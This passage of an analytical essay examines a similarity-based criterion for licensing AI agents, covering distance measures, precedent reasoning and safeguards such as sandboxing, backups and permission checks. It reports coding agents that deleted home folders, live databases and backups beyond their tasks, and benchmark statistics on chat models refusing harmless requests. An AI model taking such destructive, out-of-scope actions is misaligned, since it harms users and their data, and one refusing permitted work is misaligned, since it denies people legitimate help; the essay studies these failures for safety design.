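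So if the guard knows that a 20-tonne lorry can cross safely, lorries of up to 22 tonnes can cross safely too. The guard doesn't need to assume anything about how stress changes with weight. In Osogami's terms, the 20-tonne crossing meets the neighbour definition of strongly acceptable, with a tolerance of two tonnes. This is the most direct of the reasons for inferring that the neighbours of known safe behaviour are safe.

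Some philosophers reject Williamson's use of such margins. Williamson uses them to argue that people are not always in a position to know their own mental states, such as feeling cold. In "Luminosity Regained" (2008), Selim Berker objects that these states may depend partly on what people believe about them. That objection does not apply to the bridge, because its strength does not depend on anyone's beliefs.

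For AI agents, the main limitation is that "near" now means "indistinguishable to the observer". If the guard gets an accurate weighing machine, the margin almost disappears, and the guard can know that a 24.9-tonne lorry is safe even though a 25.1-tonne lorry is not. An agent's log is similarly precise. Anyone reading it can tell 1,000 actions from 1,001, so knowing that every sequence of 1,000 actions is safe implies nothing about sequences of 1,001.

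Williamson's principle applies more strongly to things that people cannot observe. Osogami requires an action sequence to be acceptable from every normal starting state. Williamson's principle supports a similar requirement, since for a regulator who cannot see the state to know that a sequence is safe, the sequence must be safe in every state that looks the same to the regulator. This makes it harder to claim to know that a sequence is safe. Suppose a reviewer approves a script by reading it, and a harmful version differs only by a character that looks identical on the screen. Even if the script was safe, the reviewer did not know that it was.

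For the same reason, we cannot use the principle to justify something new on the basis of a safety record. Suppose a critic doubts that the bridge can carry 22 tonnes. The guard cannot reply, "I know that 20 is safe, so 22 must be." For someone who cannot tell the two weights apart by eye, doubting that 22 tonnes is safe also means doubting that the guard knew the 20-tonne crossing was safe.

Knowing that one knows requires a further margin. A lorry must weigh at most 23 tonnes for the guard to know by eye that it is safe. For the guard to know that they know this, they must also know it in every case that looks the same, which lowers the limit to 21 tonnes. Each further level lowers the limit by another two tonnes.

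This affects Osogami's reference set, which contains options that people know to be strongly acceptable. With a tolerance of one tonne, the 20-tonne crossing is strongly acceptable if the bridge can carry 21 tonnes. For the guard to know this by eye, every crossing up to 22 tonnes must also be strongly acceptable, so the bridge must be able to carry 23 tonnes.

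## What makes two actions similar?

An AI agent's actions have no obvious measure of similarity, unlike lorries on a bridge, which can be compared by weight because weight strains the steel. Someone has to choose how to measure the distance between actions, and that choice determines which actions the criterion accepts.

### Similar in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) that calling two things similar tells us almost nothing until we say in what respect. He imagined three glasses, one of water, one of hydrochloric acid and one of water with a drop of red vegetable dye. The clear water and the acid look most alike, but a thirsty person would count the two glasses of water as most alike.

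Goodman continued that once we state the respect in which two things are similar, the word "similar" becomes unnecessary. If two glasses are similar in that both hold water, we can just say that both hold water. Suppose a regulator accepts a new agent because it resembles an approved one in having no access to bank accounts. The lack of access protects people's money whether or not the new agent resembles an approved one, so the regulator could simply ban access to bank accounts.

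This objection has less force for quantities. Saying that a 21-tonne lorry is close in weight to a 20-tonne one tells us more than saying that both have a weight, and the Lipschitz argument uses that closeness. But Goodman doubted that even a single scale settles which things are alike. In vibrations per second, middle C is much closer to the D next to it than to the C an octave higher, yet a musician may hear the two Cs as more alike.

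Satosi Watanabe proved that counting every property two actions share does not free us from choosing a respect in which to compare them. He called this result the theorem of the ugly duckling because it implies that an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans. Blumson examines it in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* Suppose an agent looks up a flight in run A, looks up a hotel in run B and wipes a server in run C. The table gives one property for each possible group of runs.

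| Property | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked up a flight | yes | no | no |
| Looked up a hotel | no | yes | no |
| Wiped a server | no | no | yes |
| Only looked something up | yes | yes | no |
| Did not look up a hotel | yes | no | yes |
| Did not look up a flight | no | yes | yes |
| Used a computer | yes | yes | yes |

Suppose run A looked up a flight, run B looked up a hotel and run C wiped a server. If every set of runs defines a property, A and B share two properties, because both only looked something up and both used a computer. A and C also share two, as do B and C. In general, any two of n things share 2^(n−2) properties. By this count, looking up a flight is as much like wiping a server as it is like looking up a hotel.

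One response is that two runs are not really similar just because neither looked up a hotel. David Lewis, quoted in *Two Conceptions of Similarity*, held that only a sparse class of properties makes things alike. Blumson argues that many theories of this kind still lead to absurd results. They also suit safety badly if they exclude negative properties, because "did not ask for confirmation" may be the most important fact about a run.

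Blumson proposes weighting properties by how natural or important they are. If "only looked something up" counts for ten and every other property for one, runs A and B have a similarity score of 11, while A and C have a score of 2. Goodman objected that importance shifts with every change of context and interest. A regulator can answer him by fixing the interest as preventing catastrophe, so that each property's weight should reflect how much it contributes to catastrophe. But a regulator who knew that would already know much of what the criterion was supposed to help them find out.

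### Length and the most dangerous sequence

Osogami prefers a distance that gives all the weight to one property, the number of actions. That puts all sequences of 1,000 actions at distance zero from one another, so any difference in their risks breaks the Lipschitz condition. Rescaling the distance does not help, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero.

The repair compares whole classes of sequences by their worst members. With h(T) as the risk of the most dangerous sequence of T actions, it assumes that

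h(T) ≤ h(T−1) + 1.

If the most dangerous sequence of 1,000 actions has a safety margin of one unit, then h(1,000) ≤ −1 and h(1,001) ≤ 0. Every sequence of 1,001 actions is therefore acceptable.

The drawback is that the evidence has to cover the worst sequence. An agent with only ten possible actions at each step has 10^1000 possible sequences of 1,000 actions. A million harmless runs may give a good estimate of the average risk under ordinary use, but they provide very little evidence about the worst case, which a capable planner might find.

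Calculating the worst case is no easier. It amounts to finding the most harmful plan without seeing the effects of any step. Osogami surveys the mathematics of planning without observations and cites a proof that finding the best plan over a fixed number of steps is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. This holds even if the planner has a complete model of the world. With no limit on the number of steps, some questions about such plans are undecidable, which means no program can answer them correctly in every case.

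Comparing classes also penalises harmless sequences for being as long as dangerous ones. To reduce this problem, Osogami proposes a separate limit for each type of agent, based on what that type can do. An agent that can only read weather reports would then belong to a class that contains no share sales. This is sensible, but most of the protection then comes from restricting the agent's actions, and very little from similarity in length.

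Even counting actions requires first deciding what makes two actions the same. Goodman noted that someone told "Do that again" after swatting a fly might reasonably ask whether to swat another fly or repeat the same movement. An agent can delete 500 files with 500 commands or with one command that names the whole folder. A regulator interested in effects would want to treat the two runs alike, even though one is 499 commands longer.

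### Edits, time warping and embeddings

A finer distance would compare the actions themselves. *Edit distance* is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. Suppose a regulator has approved a run in which an agent copies some records, checks the copy and deletes the originals. A new run that skips the check is one edit away, but it loses the records if the copying fails. Another run includes all three steps but also opens a log, writes a note and closes the log. It is three edits away and just as safe as the approved run. With a tolerance of one edit, the regulator would accept the run without the check and reject the one with the log.

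The regulator could count removing a check as ten units of distance and adding a note as a tenth of a unit. The distances would then come out in the right order, because the regulator used its knowledge of checks and notes to set the weights. For an unfamiliar kind of action, nobody would know what weight to set.

Dynamic time warping, which Osogami also mentions, can match one action in a sequence with several in another, and then adds up the differences between matched actions. A single payment of £100 is therefore at distance zero from a hundred payments of £100, because it can match every one of them exactly. The distance doesn't reflect repetition, which is one thing Osogami's limit on length is meant to control.

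Time warping is not a metric either, since going through a third sequence can be shorter than going directly. One payment of £100 is 1 unit from one payment of £101, which is 0 units from three payments of £101, but the £100 payment is 3 units from those three. The one-line proof still holds, because it does not assume that the direct route is always shortest. The zero distances are a more serious problem, because they require one payment and a hundred of the same amount to be equally risky.

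Developers can also use a neural network to learn the distance between actions. The network assigns each text, image or object a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and things with similar numbers count as close. Networks that learn from which words appear together often give opposites similar embeddings, because people write "approve the payment" and "reject the payment" in similar contexts.

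In *Worrying about the Vase* (2018), Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, proposed a safety rule based on embeddings. The rule penalises the agent for each change it makes to an object, and the penalty grows with the distance to the nearest permitted change. This resembles Osogami's criterion, with the permitted changes as the reference set, but it compares effects rather than actions.

Turner tested a simpler version, which sorts objects into classes, in 100 small simulated worlds. At reasonable levels of sensor noise, the agent with the rule caused no side effects, while an ordinary agent broke more than 80 vases. But the designer knew every kind of object that mattered in those worlds. Turner acknowledged that the rule would not penalise an agent for passing powerful magnets over a hard drive, because the drive is still a drive after its contents are erased. Turner saw no sensible way to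 represent that loss, even in an embedding.

### Requests that resemble harmful ones

Chat models offer a large-scale test of learned similarity, because developers train them on harmful requests paired with refusals and the models then have to recognise new harmful requests. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) examines how models respond when a harmless request merely resembles a harmful one. It contains 250 harmless questions that use the vocabulary of harmful ones, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). It also contains 200 harmful questions, made by changing the harmless ones as little as possible, for example by replacing the process with a person.

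Meta's Llama 2, with its original instructions, refused 38 per cent of the harmless questions outright and partly refused another 22 per cent. It refused 24 of 25 questions that stated a safe context, such as how to build a weapon in the game Minecraft. A Mistral model without safety instructions refused almost none of the harmless questions, but it also complied with even the most harmful questions. Röttger and colleagues concluded that the models were too sensitive to particular words. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to training, in which a model can learn to refuse harmless phrases because they also appear in harmful requests.

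Newer models get nearly everything right on the older tests of this kind, as Jordan (2026) found when screening six models in August 2026 for *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*. But specialised tests still show large differences.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three prompts about protein design. The prompts in each set share a task but have different targets: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ, and a toxin or a protein from an organism under the strictest controls. Refusal rates across 19 models ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 per cent.

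Grok 4.20 ranked only seventh in refusals but was the best at distinguishing the targets' risk levels. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65 per cent lower than earlier versions at distinguishing them and was no better at detecting the riskiest prompts. These scores treat refusal as the right answer for the riskiest targets, which is debatable because a protein that binds to a toxin could be the start of an antidote.

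Some refusals seem to depend on details unrelated to risk. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) describes tests in which Claude Opus 5.5 had to choose between a sure option and a gamble. In one task it refused 89 per cent of the time when the gamble came first and 1 per cent when the sure option came first. The safety filter gave no reasons, so the cause is unknown. According to *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), small models refuse more often when a prompt cites legal authority, although one might expect such a citation to make the request more acceptable.

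A high refusal rate does not always mean a model is mistaken. Four Claude models refused between 41 and 80 per cent of the items in *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models simulate text-based environments. The provider flagged nearly all of the refused requests as prohibited cyber content. The rates alone do not show how many of the refused requests were harmless.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found that models that refused more harmless requests did not tend to comply with fewer harmful ones. Across 21 models with publicly available weights, there was almost no correlation between the two rates (r = −0.03). The table shows results for four of these models on OR-Bench, a large collection of harmless prompts that look harmful, together with some toxic ones.

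| Model | Toxic prompts that led to harmful answers | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 11.1% |
| Airavata-7B | 11.7% | 40.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.7% | 0.3% |

The figures for harmful answers are less reliable than those for refusals. Al Hasan and Biswas used two language models to judge the answers. The refusal rates from the two judges correlated almost perfectly (r = 0.99), but their rates of harmful answers correlated much less closely (r = 0.36). Even so, the gap between Qwen and Airavata is too wide to explain by caution alone, since Airavata did much worse on both kinds of prompt.

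These tests concern rejecting cases that resemble known harmful ones, whereas Osogami's criterion accepts cases that resemble known safe ones, but both approaches depend on the distance used. If it puts harmful and harmless cases close together, tightening the tolerance to reject more harmful cases also rejects more harmless ones, and loosening it accepts more of both. Only a better distance can reduce both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections at once.

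### Distance by consequences

Since similar words and similar steps can lead to very different results, why not measure the results? Norm Ferns, Prakash Panangaden and Doina Precup did so in "Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes" (2004). Their *bisimulation metrics* treat two states as close if every action brings nearly the same immediate reward in both and leads to nearly the same future. In one common form, the distance between states s and t is

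d(s, t) = max over actions a of [ |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + γ W(P(s, a), P(t, a)) ].

Here r is the immediate reward, and P(s, a) gives the probabilities of the next state. The discount factor γ, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Turning one set of probabilities into the other requires moving probability between states, and W is the smallest possible total of the amounts moved, each multiplied by the distance between the two states. The definition refers to itself because W depends on d, but exactly one distance satisfies it, and a computer can approach that distance by repeated calculation.

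If V(s) is the greatest total reward that an agent can expect from state s, then

|V(s) − V(t)| ≤ d(s, t).

The first term in the formula limits the difference in immediate reward, and the second limits the difference in everything that follows. The Lipschitz condition therefore holds by construction. If r measures harm, V is the greatest harm the agent's later actions could be expected to cause, which is a reasonable basis for a risk function.

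The same idea applies to two actions in a single state. Suppose valve 16 empties a tank into a safe basin and valve 17 empties it into a river. The commands to open them differ by one character, and neither does any harm when the agent types it. If the two outcomes are 100 units apart and γ is 0.9, the distance between the commands is 0.9 × 100 = 90. If valve 17 empties into the river only one time in ten, and otherwise into the basin, the distance is 9. Pressing a button that opens valve 16 is at distance zero from typing the command that opens it, though the two actions look different.

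This distance answers Goodman's question by comparing actions with respect to harm, now and later. But calculating it requires knowing the harm (r) and the probable effects (P) of every action in every state. Osogami turned to action sequences because nobody has such a model of the world. Anyone who had one could calculate the risk of a new action directly, without comparing it with an old one.

Researchers can use experience to approximate bisimulation distances. Amy Zhang and colleagues, in "Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction" (2021), trained networks to turn camera images into embeddings whose distances are close to bisimulation distances. The networks learned to ignore irrelevant details in simulated driving, where the program received rewards and penalties as it drove. Nobody can collect such data on human extinction. If no recorded run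 ended in harm, the reward r is zero throughout the data, and the formula puts all states at distance zero from each other, including those one step from disaster.

### Paradigm cases and precedents

People often judge new cases without a model of the world. The philosopher Martin Peterson tries to use this ability in "The Value Alignment Problem: A Geometric Approach" (2019). Each moral principle has one or more paradigm cases, to which it clearly applies. The more morally similar people judge two cases to be, the closer together they are, and a new case falls under the principle whose paradigm case is nearest. In *The Ethics of Technology* (2017), Peterson used surveys to map cases in this way. Respondents rated how similar pairs of cases were, and a statistical method placed the cases so that the distances between them matched the ratings as closely as possible.

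Suppose an agent is about to release a new pesticide, and this case lies 2 units from a paradigm case for the precautionary principle and 5 units from one for cost-benefit analysis. The agent should then follow the precautionary principle. Peterson sees an advantage in not having to write down in advance a function that scores every outcome.

Peterson's method selects a principle, whereas Osogami's criterion declares an option acceptable. Peterson's method also has no tolerance, so it assigns even a very unusual case to the nearest paradigm. On the bridge, a 200-tonne lorry is nearer to the 20-tonne crossing than to any lighter one, but that is no reason to let it cross. Adding a tolerance would solve this.

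The respondents' lack of knowledge is harder to make up for. They may be good judges of whether two cases raise the same issue of fairness, but when they compare two scripts, they can only judge the effects they understand. Similarly, a forager who doesn't know that a mushroom is deadly would rate it as very similar to the edible one it resembles. People's ratings also need not behave like distances. A distance must be the same in both directions, but in psychological experiments, people typically judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China to North Korea.

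Symmetry is also a drawback for safety. Lorries of 19 and 21 tonnes are equally far from the 20-tonne crossing, but only the heavier one gives the engineer reason to worry. Lawyers take direction into account when they argue *a fortiori* ("from the stronger"). Under this form of reasoning, if a court accepted one case, it must accept another that is at least as strong in every relevant respect.

In "The Result Model of Precedent" (2004), the philosopher John Horty formally represents a past legal case by its outcome and the factors that favoured each side. A new case must go the same way if it has every factor that favoured the winner and no new factor that favours the loser.

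Suppose we judge how similar an agent's runs are by whether a person can undo each run, how many customer records it opens and how much money it spends.

| Run | Can a person undo it? | Records opened | Money spent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved run | yes | 200 | £100 | acceptable |
| Smaller run | yes | 150 | £80 | acceptable |
| Mixed run | yes | 10 | £101 | no conclusion |

The smaller run passes because it is no worse than the approved one in any respect. The argument assumes that making a run worse in one of these respects never lowers its risk. The smaller run's risk is therefore at most the approved run's, which is at most zero. The argument needs no distance, tolerance or Lipschitz constant, and the approved run need only be acceptable, not strongly acceptable.

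However, the argument cannot justify anything more dangerous than what people have already accepted. A safe bridge crossing at 20 tonnes supports allowing one at 19 tonnes, but not one at 21. Similarly, if longer sequences of actions are riskier, evidence that a sequence of 1,000 actions is safe supports allowing 999 but not 1,001, which Osogami's rule is meant to permit.

The argument also leaves many options undecided. The mixed run opens far fewer records than the approved one but spends a pound more, so the argument can't show whether it is acceptable. If runs are compared in ten independent respects, a random run has only about a one in a thousand chance of being no worse than another random run in all ten. A larger stock of approved runs helps, because a new run needs to be no worse in every respect than just one of them.

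A regulator could combine the two approaches by measuring only how much worse a new run is. The mixed run would then be £1 from the approved run, however few records it opened. This fits the Lipschitz proof, which only needs a limit on how much risk can rise. The regulator would again need a safety margin and a known rate.

Both the combined rule and the pure a fortiori argument depend on knowing which respects matter and which direction is worse. That is easy for the weight of a lorry but harder for the length of a run. The agent that copies records and deletes the originals without checking the copy takes one step fewer than the approved agent, but is more dangerous.

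## When does a small change in an action matter greatly?

An agent that deletes records without first checking the copy skips only one step, but that can be enough to lose the records. Cases like this are the main objection to any similarity-based criterion, because two actions can be close by every ordinary measure even when one is far more dangerous. The best reply depends on whether the danger comes from the software that carries out the action, from the circumstances, or from a moral fact such as consent.

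### Software gives no warning

In June 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on the US Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. He had worked on military software for years and did not oppose weapons research, but he thought nobody would be able to trust this system's software. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) traced the problem to a difference between software and most other things engineers build.

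Engineers describe traditional machines with continuous functions. Parnas wrote that such a system "can contain no hidden surprises", because small changes in its inputs cause correspondingly small changes in its outputs. A continuous function can be extremely steep, so his description is closer to the Lipschitz condition, which limits steepness. Early digital devices were not continuous, but they had so few states that engineers could test every one. Computer hardware has far more states, but it consists largely of copies of small circuits, which engineers can test separately.

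Software has too many states to test and little repetition, and the functions that describe it are not continuous. A successful test on one input is therefore weak evidence about a slightly different input, even one that lies between two inputs that passed. Parnas added that even minor changes to a military aircraft's software require extensive tests on the ground and then in flight, so engineers do not rely on the new version's resemblance to the old one when deciding whether to accept it.

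Suppose an agent has to clear out a program's temporary files. On a Linux computer, `rm` deletes files, and the letters `-rf` tell it to delete everything inside a folder without asking. Compare these two commands:

`rm -rf /home/app/tmp`

`rm -rf /home/app /tmp`

The first command deletes one folder of temporary files. The second has one extra space, so the computer reads two targets and deletes the program's entire folder, `/home/app`, and then the temporary files of every other program on the machine.

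Suppose the owner can tolerate losing 100 useful files, and let the risk g0 be the number of useful files lost, minus 100. The first command loses none, so its risk is −100. If the second loses 50,000, its risk is 49,900. The commands are one character apart, so the Lipschitz constant must be at least 50,000 per character. The first command's margin of 100 therefore guarantees safety within at most 100/50,000 = 0.002 characters, and no other command is that close.

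A bridge can also fail suddenly, holding under one lorry and collapsing under a slightly heavier one. But engineers can measure the stress in the steel as it rises gradually before the collapse, whereas no comparable quantity rises as the first command turns into the second.

A mistake of this kind happened in December 2025. According to Docker, a software company, a developer had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to clean up packages in an old project. The programmer Simon Willison published the command that the agent ran, as Willison (2025) found it in the agent's own explanation afterwards:

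`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The tilde stands for the user's home folder. According to the developer's post on Reddit, the command deleted most of the files on their Mac. Without its last three characters (a space, the tilde and a slash), it would have deleted only three project folders. *Incident 1433* in the AI Incident Database records a similar report from November 2025, in which Google's coding tool Antigravity was supposed to clear a project's cache but instead ran a deletion command on a whole drive.

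Parnas's contrast is a little too sharp, though. *Continuity and Robustness of Programs* argues that ideas of continuity are useful for software too. For example, a program might calculate the length of the shortest route between two towns. If one road becomes a kilometre longer, the answer rises by at most a kilometre, so the length satisfies a Lipschitz condition. The route itself can still change completely, because a small difference in length can make another route the shortest. A driver who cares only about distance can ignore this change, but it matters if the new route crosses a bridge that can't carry the driver's lorry.

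One could also use a better measure of distance between commands, based on their consequences. This distance is usually hard to calculate, but it is easy for deletions because a computer can list the files a command would delete before running it. By that measure, the two `rm` commands are tens of thousands of files apart. However, anyone who has the list can check that it contains nothing outside the temporary folder, without comparing the command with an earlier one.

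### The same action in different circumstances

A better measure of distance between commands does not help when the same command is run in different circumstances. In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* relied on the developer's Reddit post, which has since disappeared. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had told the agent to copy some files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone.

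The first ten of the eleven repair jobs went well. The eleventh involved rebuilding a test copy that contained 614 unusual Windows folders, which held no files of their own and pointed to the developer's live folders. While clearing up, the agent treated them as ordinary folders, followed them and deleted about 55,550 files. Only about 7,300 of those should have been deleted.

The same command to delete a folder can carry different risks depending on whether the folder holds its own files or points to someone else's. The distance between the two actions is zero when measured in characters, steps or tools used, so their different risks violate the Lipschitz condition.

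Osogami addresses this by requiring a sequence to be acceptable from every normal starting state, so the outcome depends on which states count as normal. If a regulator counts pointer folders as normal, the agent may not delete a folder without looking inside, even where doing so would be harmless. But the ten successful jobs look like good evidence for allowing the eleventh if the regulator has never heard of pointer folders.

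An agent's own earlier actions can also create the circumstances in which a small change matters greatly. Suppose a lock opens when someone enters 4-7-1-9, and opening it would be a disaster. A regulator could try all 1,000 three-digit sequences and find no harm, yet adding a 9 to 4-7-1 opens the lock. Testing similar four-digit codes would not reveal the danger either. Changing one digit of 4719 produces 36 other codes (four positions with nine alternatives each), and all of them leave the lock shut.

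The record looks perfect even though the next action could be disastrous, as with the agent that collected passwords for a power grid. A limit of three digits would keep the lock shut, but the regulator could not work out that limit from the record.

A human check after the third digit helps only if the person clears the digits already entered. Osogami's requirement covers the starting states that normally occur without the agent, and a lock with three correct digits entered is not one of them. If the person sees three harmless key presses in the log and lets the agent continue, the count of actions restarts but the digits stay entered, so the agent begins its next sequence from a state that the evidence doesn't cover.

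Including an action's circumstances in the distance measure would separate these cases. The regulator would compare "delete an ordinary folder" with "delete a pointer folder", or "press 9 on a cleared lock" with "press 9 after 4-7-1". This works when the agent can check the relevant circumstance, such as whether a folder is a pointer. When nobody knows which circumstances matter, the problem Osogami wanted to avoid returns.

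### When one fact changes the moral verdict

Suppose a hospital's agent books an operation for a patient marked "has consented" in the records. It makes the same booking for another patient, who is marked "has not consented". The records differ by one word, but only the first operation is permissible.

A regulator who gives consent a large fixed weight in the distance measure may still misjudge some actions. In *Moral Reasons* (1993), the philosopher Jonathan Dancy argues that a fact that favours an action in one situation may count for nothing, or even against it, in another. Borrowing a book from someone normally gives you a reason to return it to them, but it no longer does if you then learn that they stole it from a library.

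In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), Dancy also separates reasons from the conditions that allow them to count. A promise gives you a reason to do what you promised, but only if nobody forced you to make it. Not being forced allows the promise to count as a reason, but is not itself a further reason to keep it.

If Dancy is right, adding up weighted differences between actions can fail even when every weight is sensible in ordinary cases. For example, a bank's agent should normally tell both holders of a joint account about a new address, and a regulator would treat a run that omits the notice as worse. But if one holder has fled abuse by the other, sending the notice causes the harm. The weight on "sent a notice" would then need the opposite sign.

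Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge reply in *Principled Ethics* (2006) that reasons can depend on context and still follow principles, because a principle can include the conditions under which a fact counts as a reason. "Notify both holders unless one is hiding from the other" is such a principle. The disagreement matters for a safety criterion because a designer can build a finite list of exceptions into a distance measure or a prohibition, but if the exceptions are endless, any fixed distance measure will sometimes treat a wrong act as close to a right one.

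Moral reversals are a smaller problem for Osogami than for someone using similarity to approve ordinary business conduct. His concern is existential risk, and consent does not directly affect the probability of human extinction. A criterion for medical or financial agents would have to take consent into account.

### Effects that nobody can foresee

Philosophers have also argued that trivial acts can make an enormous difference. In "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000), James Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman on a whim, and one of her descendants is Adolf Hitler. Lenman concludes that we have almost no idea which of our acts will have the best consequences overall.

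Suppose an agent can send an email at 9:00:00 or one second later. The delay slightly changes when the recipient leaves the office, which changes whom they meet and eventually which children are born. One of the two emails may lead to a war that the other would have prevented. If tiny changes have such effects, one might think that no action can be judged safe because it resembles a safe one.

The two emails have very different outcomes but the same foreseeable risk, because nobody has any reason to connect the war with one time rather than the other. If the probability of a war is p either way, the difference in risk is |p − p| = 0, which satisfies any Lipschitz condition. The extra space in the deletion command does change the foreseeable risk, because anyone who knows how the computer reads spaces can predict the damage. Osogami's criterion concerns risk, so it has to account for the extra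 space but not for the difference between the emails' outcomes.

Lenman distrusts the step from having no evidence either way to assigning equal probabilities. In "Cluelessness" (2016), Hilary Greaves defends this step for cases like the emails, but identifies harder cases in which we have reasons on both sides and cannot tell how they balance. For example, a charity that prevents malaria saves lives and also affects the future size of the population. There are serious arguments both that this population effect is good and that it is bad, so the effects do not simply cancel out.

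Greaves's harder cases would be a problem for an agent that allocates a health budget, but small differences between its options would not be the cause. A regulator who cannot say how risky a new budget is has the same difficulty with last year's budget. The cases therefore give us reason to doubt whether anyone can know which options belong in the reference set, but they provide little evidence about whether nearby options have similar risks.

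### Removing the dangerous actions

Osogami proposes to deal with the sudden jumps in risk by keeping the most dangerous actions away from the agent. Humans usually design the action space, so they can leave out anything inherently dangerous, such as launching a nuclear weapon. Osogami says the space should contain only actions that are acceptable on their own in normal states, such as writing a document, searching the web or using an external tool. He wants regulators to prohibit any agent with access to an action that could be catastrophic by itself.

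Osogami expects the procedure for getting a licence to encourage this. Developers would define the action space themselves, and they want the agent to be useful, so they would have to work out, explicitly or implicitly, everything it may do. He writes that if the possible actions are too open-ended for anyone to ensure each one is safe, "such an agent is not yet fit for deployment."

This reply shrinks the set of options on which the Lipschitz condition has to hold. If opening valve 17 would poison a river, the developer gives the agent a button for valve 16 and no way to type a valve number, so it no longer matters that 16 and 17 look alike. Similarly, an agent could have a "clear temporary files" tool that takes no further instructions, so that a misplaced space could not make it delete more than intended.

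The command line is a much harder test. It adds only one tool to an agent's action space, but the agent can use that tool to do almost anything the computer can do. A standard keyboard can produce more than 10^39 different texts of exactly 20 characters, the length of the first deletion command, so a developer cannot list all the dangerous ones. If the developer blocks `rm`, the agent can delete the same folder with `find` or by writing a short program.

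A theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953 implies that no automatic checker can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether running it would delete a particular file. A checker can reject every program it cannot prove harmless, but it will then also reject many useful ones.

It is better to restrict what commands can affect than to restrict their wording. If the agent works under a user account that may change files only in `/home/app/tmp`, and it runs the command with the extra space, the computer deletes the temporary files but blocks deletion of the rest of the program, so the extra space does little damage. After an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a customer's live database in July 2025, the company's remedies included separate databases for development and live use (Fortune, 2025). An agent confined to the development database can make the same mistake without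 affecting the customer's data.

Such restrictions become less effective as the agent's work becomes more general. A coding agent often needs to install software, use the internet and change the project itself. Osogami's standard would allow some risk of losing the project, since that is not an existential catastrophe. But a single command can also start a program that runs for weeks, contacts other computers or directs other agents, and nobody can examine all such commands in advance. Taken literally, his standard rules out an agent with an unrestricted command line and an internet connection, which is close to what some developers already give their coding agents.

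Osogami could accept that consequence, since he intends his rules to slow the spread of autonomous agents. His reply then covers actions that are always dangerous, provided that designers can identify them. It does not cover actions that are harmful only in some circumstances, such as deleting a folder when it is a pointer, or adding a digit after three others. He relies on the limit on length to prevent harmful combinations. A hospital also cannot remove "book an operation" from its agent's actions because some patients have not consented, but it can build a tool that refuses to book without a signed form.

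### Safeguards for agents that keep general tools

Developers who want to let the AI keep using the command line can try to make its actions reversible. An extra space in a command can still delete 50,000 files, but if someone can restore them in an hour, the mistake does much less harm because the owner loses only an hour's work.

In November 2026, Claude deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, during a task that only required renumbering pages. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that Baude recovered the files because Dropbox, the online storage service, kept earlier versions that Claude could not reach.

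Other agents have had access to the backups. In April 2026 an agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, deleted the company's live database and its backups with a single request to the cloud provider. The request took nine seconds and would count as one action under Osogami's rule. PC Gamer reported that the incident ended well because the provider stepped in. In the case of the 48,218 files, the agent also destroyed the stored copies and history that the developer's version-control system needed to restore them.

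Reversibility therefore protects against mistaken deletions and edits, including those caused by unusual circumstances, as long as the backups are complete and the agent cannot access them. It does not protect against a leaked password, an operation performed without the patient's consent or, by definition, an irreversible catastrophe.

Another option is for the agent to ask permission before risky actions. *The Concept of Action Criticality in AI Safety* (Spielberg and Azaria, 2021) proposes scoring each action's criticality from 0 to 1 according to its potential harm, and having the agent ask a human only when the score exceeds a threshold. The paper describes what a model for calculating the score might look like but does not build one.

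An action may get a high score because its description applies a destructive verb to something valuable, as in smashing a laptop, or because it involves a dangerous object. Adding detergent to a salad is dangerous, but the model may also give a high score to adding it to the laundry, because both actions involve detergent. Spielberg and Azaria accept such false alarms because telling the two apart would take a more intelligent model than they want to require. The phrase "putting a baby on a balcony" contains no dangerous word, though the action could be deadly in freezing weather. For such cases, the owner lists the people and things that matter most, and the agent asks before every action that involves them.

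The method of combining these scores matters. Spielberg and Azaria mention both the maximum and a weighted sum as possibilities. If an action scores 1 for its object and 0 in the other two respects, the maximum is 1 but the average is only 0.33, which could fall below the threshold. The maximum is safer because a harmless verb cannot offset a dangerous object.

One proposal for setting the threshold is to ask people which actions in a sample should require permission, then choose the highest threshold that catches, say, 95 per cent of those. Of every 1,000 actions that should require permission, the agent would then carry out about 50 without asking. The model also has to score actions it has never seen, based on examples that people have rated. If it learns that one deletion command was harmless and gives a low score to another that differs by a space, the objection that a small change can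 make a harmless action harmful applies to the model too.

Asking permission works best where the possible harm is visible in the action. A cautious model would flag every use of `rm -rf`, including deletions of pointer folders, but the human would still have to notice the extra space in the command or find out where the folder points. Asking can also deal with consent if the agent asks the person whose consent is needed. It would fail in the combination lock example, because each digit looks harmless when the agent enters it.

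One could instead keep the similarity criterion but require smoothness only with high probability. Learning theorists call such a condition *probabilistic Lipschitzness*, and it allows a function to change abruptly in a small proportion of cases. The deletion command fits this condition quite well. Of the about 2,000 ways to insert one character into `rm -rf /home/app/tmp`, nearly all produce an error, do nothing or delete only temporary files, but roughly one in a hundred deletes far more.

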